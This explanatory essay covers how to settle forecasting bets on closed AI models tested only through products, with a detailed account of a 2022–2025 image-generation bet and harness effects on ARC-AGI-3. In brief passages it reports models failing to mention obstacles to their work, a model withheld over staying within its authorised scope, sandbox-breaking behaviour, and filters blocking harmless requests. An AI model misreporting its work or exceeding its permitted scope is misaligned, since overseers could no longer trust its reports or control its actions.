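# How to resolve capability questions about closed AI models that can be tested only through a product

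## What makes these questions hard to settle

Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence usually have a deadline. One might ask whether a given model will solve a certain kind of puzzle, or draw a correct picture, by the end of the year. People bet on these questions with real or play money, and others use the odds to estimate where the technology is heading. Someone eventually has to decide what happened, but with many of the most watched systems that person cannot run a proper test because the model is closed. Its developer keeps the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) private, and outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms.

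### How a forecasting question works

A question centres on its resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it settles as YES or NO, and has a deadline by which those conditions must hold. Participants put up stakes. On a prediction market, they typically buy shares that pay 1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO, so a price of 0.40 means that traders see roughly a 40 per cent chance of YES. A resolver then rules on the question. Depending on the platform, the ruling may come from the market creator (the person who wrote the question), a member of staff, a judge whom the parties named beforehand, or a vote. The resolver can also void the question, which some platforms show as "N/A" or "annulled", and participants then get their stakes back.

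Closed models rarely come with anything like the official count that settles a question about an election, and this affects the market price long before the deadline. Suppose traders think it 90 per cent likely that a model can do some task, but only 60 per cent likely that, if it can, anybody will demonstrate this to the resolver in time. If the resolver rules NO whenever no demonstration arrives, a YES share is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A reader who takes 54 per cent as the chance that the model can do the task is 36 points below the traders' estimate, and cannot tell this from the price alone.

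### Levels of access

How bad this gets depends mostly on what kind of access the tester has. An API is a programming interface through which outsiders send a model many inputs automatically. A product interface is the app or website that ordinary customers use. With relayed access, someone on the inside, often an employee, runs an outsider's prompts and sends back the outputs. From most access to least:

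| Level | What the tester controls | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version, settings, surrounding software, number of runs | Any result, including the model's internal workings, even years later |
| API with a fixed version | The exact input, the named version, some settings, large numbers of runs | Success rates, and whether other people get the same ones |
| Product interface | The prompt and a choice from a menu | The answer on the screen and the model name beside it |
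| Relayed access | The wording of the prompts, if the go-between keeps to it | The outputs that the go-between passes on |
| Published claims only | Nothing | Whether the claim is consistent and whether anyone independent confirms it |

Professional evaluators use a different scale of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals or the ability to train the model further on custom data, and white-box access opens the internals fully. All three assume that the developer has agreed to give the evaluator access. People who have only the commercial product fall below all three levels. According to the paper, their results call for caution because guardrails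 can obscure what the model can do and rate limits can leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. The resolver of a typical bet has only this product access, or is a row or two lower in the table.

Even API access is less dependable than its row in the table suggests. Third-party access depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and a fixed version can be tested only while the developer keeps it running. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a secondary roundup of the companies' own pages. After that, API customers can no longer rerun a test to settle a disputed bet about either model. API customers also have limited control over settings. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic tells API users of Claude Fable 5.2, its new top model, to leave out the settings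 that govern randomness, and that they cannot switch off the model's reasoning.

### What a product interface can hide

When a tester types a question into an app, the answer depends partly on the developer's choices. Most of these are ordinary product design and make the product better, but they also mean that two people who type the same words may be testing different things.

The model normally receives a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer, before it receives the user's question. An instruction to keep replies short could make a model skip its working and get a logic puzzle wrong. OpenAI found in two tests that its GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. In November 2026 it added instructions in Codex, its programming tool, that reduce these omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para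 ChatGPT* (2026). Anyone who tests the same models without those instructions may well see more omissions.

A model's answers depend partly on chance, and sampling settings change the odds. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a puzzle depends on a single word, and the model gives the right word a probability of 70 per cent and the wrong word 30 per cent. At T = 1, it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5, this rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to about 60 per cent. An app user normally cannot see or set T.

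The answer may also come from a different model from the one the tester meant to test. Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* describes a menu in AI Mode, the chat-style part of Google Search, that offers Google's strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and options called Auto and Fast. TecAdmin says the default is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper everyday model. A tester who forgets to use the menu has therefore probably tested Hydrogen, even if the write-up names Carbon.

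Safety filters can cause a similar switch that the user never chose. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, an older model replies instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A resolver who gives Fable a biology problem may therefore end up grading Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the rate of such switches for the first Fable at under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic's early testing of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than the previous version. A chessboard riddle will probably not trigger a switch, but a protein design problem is more likely to than the average suggests, because the average covers every session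 and the filters target biology.

Tools matter most when the answer is already online, since a model with web search may look up the answer to a riddle that it could not reason out. A model that can run code may count the letters in a paragraph with a short program instead of guessing. Some apps also have memory, which carries over notes from earlier conversations, so a tester who explains the solution in one conversation may unintentionally give the model the answer for the next.

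A developer can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, so a failure in March and a success in April may come from two different systems. For example, according to TecAdmin, API requests for gemini-2.5-pro go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December 2026. Google announced that change, but developers don't have to announce every adjustment to an app.

### Capability and observed behaviour

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. A tester sees behaviour, which is what the system did in one session under conditions the tester may only partly know. Most bets are about capabilities, but behaviour is the only evidence available to settle them.

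Even careful testing can give different results for the same model. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports two runs that Epoch AI did of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems, one by hand through the app and one through the API. The model solved six problems in each run but eight across the two, so each run missed two problems that the model solved in the other. If someone had bet on one of those four problems, the ruling would have depended on which run the resolver checked.

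Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, been blocked by a filter, or sampled an unlucky token early on. Success is better evidence, though the model may have guessed luckily or copied a solution from the web. Charnock and colleagues hold that fuller access would reduce both kinds of error, missed capabilities and overestimated ones. In one of their examples, which closely matches testing through a chat product, an evaluator who can read the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model failed to answer for lack of ability or because of a safety instruction.

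Elicitation means bringing out a system's best performance through better prompts, tools, more time and repeated attempts, and it is slow. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Charnock and colleagues also warn that results from black-box testing are sensitive to the evaluator's choice of elicitation techniques. Even a specialist team can produce a shallow estimate after a week of testing, so a resolver with one evening and a daily message limit should expect to miss some of the model's capabilities.

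The harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and manages its memory during a test. Charnock and colleagues, who call it scaffolding, note that it can significantly affect performance even when the underlying model stays the same. An app is in effect a harness that the developer built for customers, not for settling bets. People can therefore disagree about what "the model can do it" means. One bettor may mean the best result an expert could get from the system with a purpose-built harness, while another means what a paying customer gets by typing the question into the app. Both readings are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite rulings on the same evidence.

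### Why the problem persists in 2026

Developers do not always hold back API access. OpenAI launched its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its apps and its API at the same time, according to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. API access matters to a resolver because it at least lets outsiders measure performance themselves. Every performance figure in the announcement came from tests that OpenAI chose, as Infobae points out, and the announcement included no independent measurements.

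Other frontier systems are harder to reach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, without some of the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security relays Anthropic's figure that Mythos rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities on the company's own benchmark. Members of the public have only this published claim as evidence. They cannot check it through Fable, although Fable has the same weights, because Fable blocks high-risk security tasks and hands them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

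A question's deadline can also pass before the public can test the model. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026 and gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month got it on 10 November. For about two weeks, almost nobody could test a model that the press had already covered, and a question with a deadline of 31 October would have closed during that time. Sometimes the public never gets access. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over concerns about how well it stayed within its authorised scope and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anyone who had bet on what GPT-6.1 Astra could do had no public system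 to test.

A developer may also release a close relative of the system that made the news. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in an app, without an API at first, after a related model had earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google called the public version a "variation" of the gold-medal model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* cites Google's internal evaluations, in which the public version scored 61 per cent on the same olympiad, equivalent to a bronze. A bet on "Deep Think" that did not specify the version could have been resolved as either yes or no.

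Settling these questions takes several steps, and a mistake in an early step is hard to fix later. The question's author has to state which system it covers and what counts as success. Once people have bet, the market creator may need to clarify how the criteria will be read without changing the bet itself. People with better access then provide evidence, and the resolver has to weigh it, perhaps run a test by hand, and find out which system produced the answers. The resolver must also decide how many attempts to allow and what a failure means, and at the deadline must choose between YES, NO, void and waiting for more evidence. A 2022 bet on image generation, which took until 2025 to settle, ran into most of these difficulties.

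## A worked case: the image-generation bet of 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions within three years. Although anyone could compare the pictures with the instructions, the bet went through a premature victory claim, a retraction, a panel of outside raters and a change of judge before it ended.

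### The terms

The dispute began with DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image generator. When Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid beside them and a green table underneath, it drew most of the shapes and colours but got the arrangement wrong. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which is the ability to work out what a sentence means from its parts and how they relate. A model with this skill would draw a horse riding an astronaut differently from an astronaut riding a horse. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix the problem within months. Vitor thought it reflected a fundamental gap in these systems, and called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

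In *My Bet*, Alexander based his confidence on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple prompts that the language model GPT-2 failed. When Alexander tried nine of them on an advanced version of GPT-3, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL·E 3, bigger but otherwise much the same, that would solve DALL·E 2's problems too. He also allowed that Marcus might still be right about true intelligence, even if later models could handle the examples.

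The two settled on five prompts, each of which combined a style with a scene:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

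The test would take place on 1 June 2025, using whichever image generator Alexander judged best at the time. Either party could run the prompts or persuade someone else with access to do so. The generator would produce ten images per prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" on three of the five prompts, and otherwise Vitor would win. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms in full, including the clause that made Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, the judge if the two disagreed.

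The terms were careful for a bet made in a comment thread, but they did not cover a generator that refused a prompt or a win before the agreed date. Both came up within three months.

### Imagen and the robots

Google had announced two image generators by then, Imagen in May 2022 and PARTI in June, but had released neither to the public. Alexander used the clause about helpers. He wrote in *Open Thread 242* that he had begged for someone to run his prompts, and that a Google employee had asked for permission and then run them as he wanted. This kind of relayed access is near the bottom of the scale.

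In September, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. PARTI got two, and DALL·E 2 and a newer generator called Stable Diffusion got none. PARTI drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, so it would have matched Imagen without the limit of ten.

Most of those three months had little to do with progress in AI. Google had announced Imagen before the bet was made, and Alexander thought it had probably been good enough all along, but he had needed that long to find someone who would run it. Evidence of a closed model's ability may appear only when somebody gets access, which may be long after the model first had the ability.

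Google's safety rules stopped Imagen from drawing people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Even then, the new prompts set off a surprising number of safety warnings.

Rewording a prompt to satisfy a provider's rules can make the test easier or harder. Alexander later wrote that DALL·E 2 tended to combine the elements of a prompt in whatever way looked most plausible, so it put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. By the same logic, a generator trained on many images of men in top hats will tend to put the hat on the man instead of the cat. The training data probably included far fewer robots in top hats, so replacing the man with a robot may well have made the cat prompt easier. The farmer prompt probably got harder, because the figure now had to be recognisable as both a robot and a farmer.

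Alexander made an allowance only for the harder case. In 2022 he called the robot a "not-in-the-original-bet demand" that had complicated the farmer, noted that the robot wore a little hat, and gave Imagen the point. He had changed the prompt and then relaxed the marking because of the change. Without that allowance, Imagen would have scored two out of five by his own count, too few for him to announce a win.

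In the 2025 retrospective, Alexander described the swap differently, writing that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". Most likely he made the substitution alone and misremembered it three years later. Both accounts could be true if Vitor had accepted the change after the original terms were set, but in *Open Thread 390*, published the same month, Alexander conceded that Vitor was right to complain that he had "slightly shifted terms to deal with model limitations" without consulting him.

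Alexander could have marked the original prompts as failures, since all five scenes include a person and a system that will not draw people fails most of them by default. That ruling would have been fair for the product Google was willing to run, but it would have revealed very little about whether Imagen could arrange a scene, which is what the two were arguing about. Alternatively, he could have asked Vitor to accept the robots before anyone saw a picture, since afterwards each side knows which wording favours it. He could also have measured the effect of the swap by running both versions of each prompt through DALL·E 2, which accepted both people and robots. Imagen might have reacted differently, but a large gap between the two versions would have been a warning that robots made the scenes easier.

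### Ten raters and a retraction

Many of Alexander's readers did not think three of the pictures were correct. Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, decided to ask people who rate AI outputs for a living. Surge sells this kind of evaluation, so it had a commercial reason to get involved but no stake in the answer.

Ten raters judged whether each image accurately matched its prompt. Nine accepted one of the cat images, and seven accepted two others. The dissenters doubted that the setting was a factory, that the robot was looking at the cat, or that the picture looked like an oil painting. The raters split five to five on the best llama image. Some thought the globe near the animal's rear was not a bell, and others were unsure whether the llama or the robot was carrying it. Alexander had counted the farmer prompt as a success, but no rater thought any of the robots looked like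 a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt clearly passed and that the bet should stay open.

The verdict of one out of five depends on how the votes are counted. If a picture needs approval from at least half of the raters, the llama passes and Imagen scores two. If it needs more than half, Imagen scores one. If the raters must be unanimous, which is a defensible reading of "correct in every particular", the cat fails too and the score is zero. Alexander needed three, so he lost under all three rules, but if he had needed two, the result would have depended on a voting rule that the bet did not state.

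Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and had them guess the prompts. In the sample of guesses that Surge published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. One person placed the llama's bell around its neck, and another had it hanging from the snout. The raven sat on the robot's head instead of its shoulder. Chen admitted that he had not noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, and said this was easy to miss for someone who expected to see the astronaut holding it.

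Blind description guards against wishful marking because the describers do not know what they are supposed to find. It is also harsher than a yes-or-no vote, because people leave out details that are present but dull. Failing to mention the factory is therefore weak evidence that it is missing, while a wrong description, such as a bell around the neck, is much stronger evidence against the image. Image quality also matters, and Surge AI acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper copies in which the lipstick was visible.

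In a final comparison, 20 raters scored Imagen against DALL·E without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL·E on two. One of those two was the farmer prompt, on which Alexander had passed Imagen and failed DALL·E 2. The raters narrowly preferred Imagen on the cat prompt, but its wording leaves it unclear whether the cat or its observer wears the hat.

Alexander withdrew his claim, saying that one or two prompts matched instead of three, and apologised to Vitor and others. *Edwin Chen*, a page in an unofficial archive of the blog, reproduces his notice. The bet went back to its original date.

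### Two out of five, then five out of five

By the end of 2022, other people were forecasting the outcome. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) added a condition in its title that the model had to win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", which the original bet did not require. This public forecasting question therefore depended on the opinion of Chen, who had started as a volunteer critic.

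In January 2024 Surge AI ran the prompts through DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, generating ten images per prompt with each model, and had five raters judge them. Both models could draw people, so robots no longer had to stand in for them. All 50 Midjourney images failed. DALL·E 3, which Alexander had named in advance as the likely solution, passed two prompts, one short of the number needed. Nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images were good, but it never put a bell on the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth.

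It was debatable whether two of its fox pictures matched the prompt, so Surge asked people who write image prompts for a living to describe them without seeing the prompt. In one picture, they saw a fox in red lipstick floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person saw a cherry in its mouth and another saw a tongue. Neither picture passed, because the first didn't show the astronaut holding the fox and the second didn't show recognizable lipstick.

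The Metaculus question resolved NO, though both reported forecasts favoured YES. Alexander wrote that users on prediction markets had given a 62 per cent probability that Chen would grant him the win that year, but he did not name a market. Metaculus shows a community prediction of 90 per cent from 85 forecasters. The figures could come from different platforms, or from different times in the year the question was open, but neither source explains the difference. It matters when judging the crowd's accuracy, because the common squared-error penalty is 0.81 for a 90 per cent forecast of something that does not happen, more than twice the 0.38 for a 62 per cent forecast. Some forecasters blamed Chen, the judge, and one called him an asshole.

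They could have made the better complaint that the question covered any image model, while Surge had tested just two that it could access. It had not tested Google's models, which had produced the original controversy. The NO resolution therefore showed only that two well-known products had failed to satisfy Chen, not that no model could.

Google's generator came up again in late 2024, when someone claimed that it had passed the test in September. They had not posted the pictures and could not remember all the details. A similar claim about Imagen 3 in December included images, and Alexander would have given them three out of five, enough to win. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer, and let the bet continue. He could presumably have turned to Gwern, whom the terms had named from the start.

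On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All five pictures matched, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, though the colour of the basketball was a judgement call. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander needed only three matches, so he would have won without that picture.

| Scene | Imagen, marked by Alexander, 2022 | Imagen, marked by Surge AI, 2022 | DALL·E 3, marked by Surge AI, 2024 | GPT-4o, marked by Alexander and Gwern, 2025 |
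|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | Pass (9 of 10 raters) | Pass (9 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Llama | Pass | Split (5 of 10 raters) | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Farmer | Pass | Fail | Pass (2 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In the llama row, half of the raters accepted an Imagen picture in 2022, yet a newer generator did far worse in 2024. Steady improvement should have produced the reverse, so Imagen's llama was probably a lucky near miss. Alexander eventually came round to this view, writing that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models because those models got some scenes right by coincidence.

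### Marcus's objections

Marcus had refused to take the bet seriously from the beginning. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he compared Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that was famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when he saw his trainer tense up at the correct number. The trainer sincerely believed Hans could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the effect, partly by using questioners who did not know the answers.

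The comparison fits Imagen only loosely, because the employee submitted fixed prompts and nobody gave the model hints. It fits the marking much better. Alexander knew what each picture was meant to contain, and he saw a robot with a hat as a farmer. Surge's guessing exercise removed that knowledge, much as Pfungst had done, and the guessers did not see a farmer.

Marcus's complaint about access was more concrete. He had repeatedly asked Google to let scientists test Imagen and received no reply. Tristan Thrush, lead author of the compositionality benchmark Winoground, had offered to help Google run it and heard nothing for almost four months. Alexander, a friendly writer, then got results from Imagen. A few months earlier, he had also thanked OpenAI for access to its tools and noted Marcus's claim that it had refused him the same access.

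Alexander replied that Google had not "snookered" him, since he had made the request and any fault was his own. He worried that accusing the company of deception would make it less willing to help amateurs in future. His account rules out the idea that Google planned the episode. The selection problem remains, because Google still decided whose prompts to run and did not run the sceptics' prompts.

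Marcus objected that five prompts were far too few, that ten tries at each were generous, and that Alexander had tested several models and reported the best. He illustrated the last point with coins. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3 per cent, of landing heads five times in a row. If five coins are each tossed five times, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is about 15 per cent. Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had scored only four and had forgotten to test Midjourney. Alexander had also run no significance test. Winoground had 400 examples, or 1,600 image-caption pairings. Each example required a system to match two images to two captions that used the same words in a different order. The models that Thrush's team tested did little better than chance, while humans scored about 90 per cent.

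Some of Marcus's criticism doesn't apply to the bet. The terms Vitor accepted allowed ten images and let Alexander pick the best generator. Winoground tests whether a system can recognise a scene, while the bet was about drawing one. But Alexander had also presented the result as evidence about AI progress, and Marcus's criticism of that was sound. Alexander granted that he had a point about how sure anyone should be after five examples, but said he had claimed only "some evidence". Google had sent Alexander ten images per prompt, and he had published four, always including the best one. Those four were enough to apply a best-of-ten rule, but they made the model appear to succeed more often than it did.

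Three years later, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed mastery of compositionality. Alexander had described the bet in those terms in the first sentence of his retrospective. The prompts had been public since 2022, so they or pictures made for them could have entered the training data. Marcus also found new failures within minutes. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle, it got the scene wrong four times in a row.

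Alexander answered the worry about training data by saying that GPT-4o also succeeded on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own article supports this, reporting that the model correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a red basketball resting on a blue frisbee. But Alexander's retrospective also contains evidence for Marcus's larger point. When asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven carrying a key, GPT-4o could not get the image quite right.

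The two men therefore agreed on most of the facts. GPT-4o could handle a scene with three or four elements, including scenes that nobody had published before, but it failed as the number of elements grew. Marcus had the stronger argument about what the bet showed, because five successes are not enough to establish mastery when a few repeatable failures can refute it. He offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

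### Who decided what

"Who won?" turned out to contain several separate decisions, and the terms had prepared for only some of them.

| Decision | What the terms provided | Who decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who may run the prompts | Either party, or a helper with access | Alexander, through a Google employee in 2022 and a reader in 2025 |
| Substitution: whether a reworded prompt counts | Nothing | Alexander |
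| Attempts: how many images, models and test dates | Ten images per prompt, one model, one date | Alexander, who tried four models almost three years early |
| Judging: who marks the pictures, and how strictly | Gwern, if the parties disagreed | Alexander, then Surge AI, then Gwern |
| Meaning: what a win shows about AI | Nothing | Nobody; Alexander and Marcus still disagreed in July 2025 |

Vitor, who had half the money at stake, does not appear in the right-hand column. He conceded in July 2025, but pointed out that Alexander had claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that he had treated Vitor badly, and apologised.

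## Stating which system is being tested and what counts as success

Alexander and Vitor fixed five prompts, a date and a number of images, and Alexander still ended up deciding alone whether robots could stand in for people. Most questions about closed models leave more open than that. "Will the next GPT be able to solve this?" could be about a model working alone or an app with a search engine, and about a system in a laboratory or one that customers can buy. The author can settle most of this before anyone bets by making five choices:

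1. the bare model, or a product with its tools
2. a system that merely exists, one that the developer has announced, or one that the public can use by the deadline
3. default settings, or the best performance anyone can get
4. one system, or several combined
5. the scoring rule

The right choice depends on what the author wants to learn and what the resolver will be able to check. A precise rule is not much better than a vague one if nobody can verify it from outside.

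### The bare model or the product

A ban on tools makes sense when people want to compare reasoning. The author of Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve...* wanted to know whether top large language models (LLMs) would still fail at some such task at the end of 2024. The author imagined people working with pen and paper, and so denied the models a code interpreter and internet access. (Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money.)

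Tools can change what a test measures. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a setup in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

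If the question's author cares about what customers can get done, the product with its tools is the natural system to test. The resolver also then doesn't have to check whether the model ran code, which an app may not show.

Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* shows how hard it is to write a rule about tools. In Lonpos, the player fills a board completely with pieces made of joined beads, and in this version the pieces form a pyramid. The author wanted the model to reason its way to a solution, so the prompt had to stay under 300 words and could not list the shape of every piece. A short description and a picture, roughly what a child would get, were supposed to be enough. The prompt also could not explicitly ask the model to write a program that solves the puzzle by brute force, trying one arrangement after another.

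That last rule restricts only what the user types. A model with a code tool may write that program without being asked, and the prompt would still obey the rule. To exclude this, the author would have to ban running code altogether. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce through an API, where the caller generally chooses which tools the model gets, and much harder in an app.

The author dealt with web search better. When a trader asked about it, the author allowed searching but wanted the model to be able to generate ten or more solutions on request. The author knew of no website with a stored set of solutions, so a model that keeps producing new ones is probably not copying. Anyone can check the solutions in the outputs without knowing what the app did in the background. The wording leaves unclear whether the model must give ten solutions to one puzzle or solve ten puzzles.

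The criteria also called for a prompt that "any user" could submit to get the solution. Since a model's answers vary by chance, a strict reader could reject a good prompt after one failed rerun. Specifying a required success rate, such as three successes in five reruns, would have prevented this.

### Existing, announced or publicly available

A question about what exists anywhere, including inside a company, comes closest to measuring the state of the technology, but the resolver has to rely on what the developer says, as with the claims about the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone can look up the date of an announcement, but the developer chooses what to announce, and access may come later, as it did with Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, in September 2026, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming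 days".

Requiring public availability lets outsiders test the system themselves, but the market price then partly reflects the developer's release policy, which may be a nuisance to someone who only wants to forecast ability. "Public" also needs a definition. Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?* reproduces the terms of a contract on GPT-5's release date from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. An open beta or open rolling waitlist counted as public, but a closed beta or private access did not, so a model could count as public while the resolver was still on the waitlist. The question about text-based tasks instead required at least tens of thousands of users without ties to any one organisation. A large programme for businesses could meet that number before ordinary customers could sign up.

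If the model has no name yet, the question's author has to say how to recognise it. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2 of...* asked about new problems from Project Euler, a series of mathematical programming challenges. A model qualified if OpenAI staff consistently called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, if a credible source estimated that its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if more than 70 per cent of the author's Twitter followers considered it GPT-4's successor in a poll, should the author run one. Under the naming test, the question is about GPT-4.5, which came out before GPT-5. But an even earlier model with a different name could have qualified under either of the other tests, so two traders could reasonably have had different models in mind.

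The version that earned the result should be the one the public can use. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version.

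### Default settings or the best anyone can get

Default settings are easy to reproduce and show what a typical user will see. Best elicitation is closer to what people usually mean by a capability, but it makes a NO hard to defend, because somebody may find a better prompt the next day. The creator of the question about text-based tasks allowed "the best prompt anyone can find". When a trader asked what would happen if somebody submitted a task on 31 December and the model failed at first, the creator answered that they could wait a few weeks if in doubt. As a compromise, the Lonpos question lets people search for the best prompt but limits it to 300 words.

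"Default" can be ambiguous. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, and the scores differed by 37 percentage points. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that grows too long.

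| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than on the Standard harness at the highest. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. On the Standard harness, the low setting did worse than no reasoning, so a question has to specify both the harness and the effort level.

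OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. On the public set of games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent under these conditions and 38.3 per cent with its reasoning retained and compaction on.

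OpenAI's recommendation calls for caution because the settings raise its own scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm the size of the effect. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT and Codex use both features, so for a bet about what customers get, the Provider Adapter is closer to the default, although it is not the ChatGPT app. The Standard harness is better for a bet about which company's model is best at unfamiliar games, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores with separate labels.

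A question might ask whether an OpenAI model will score at least 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Astra's 99.9 per cent on one harness resolves it as YES, but its 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness leaves it open. Journalists mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that the outlet's own coverage did this, says Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's score is still eight times Sol's.

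### One system or several combined

Traders on Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* argued at length about what counts as part of a model. The question used an earlier ARC test, in which a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. It would resolve YES if there were "public demonstrations of GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%" of the puzzles in 2024.

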